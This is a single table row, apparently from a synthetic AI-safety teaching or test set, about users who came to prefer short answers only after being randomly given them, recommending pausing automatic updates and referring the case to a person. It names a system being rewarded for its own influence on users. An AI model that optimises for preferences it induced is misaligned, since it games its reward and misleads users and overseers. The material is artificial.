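| Only users who were given short answers at random have come to prefer them | Pause automatic updates and refer the case to a person | Acting automatically, because the system would be rewarded for its own influence |
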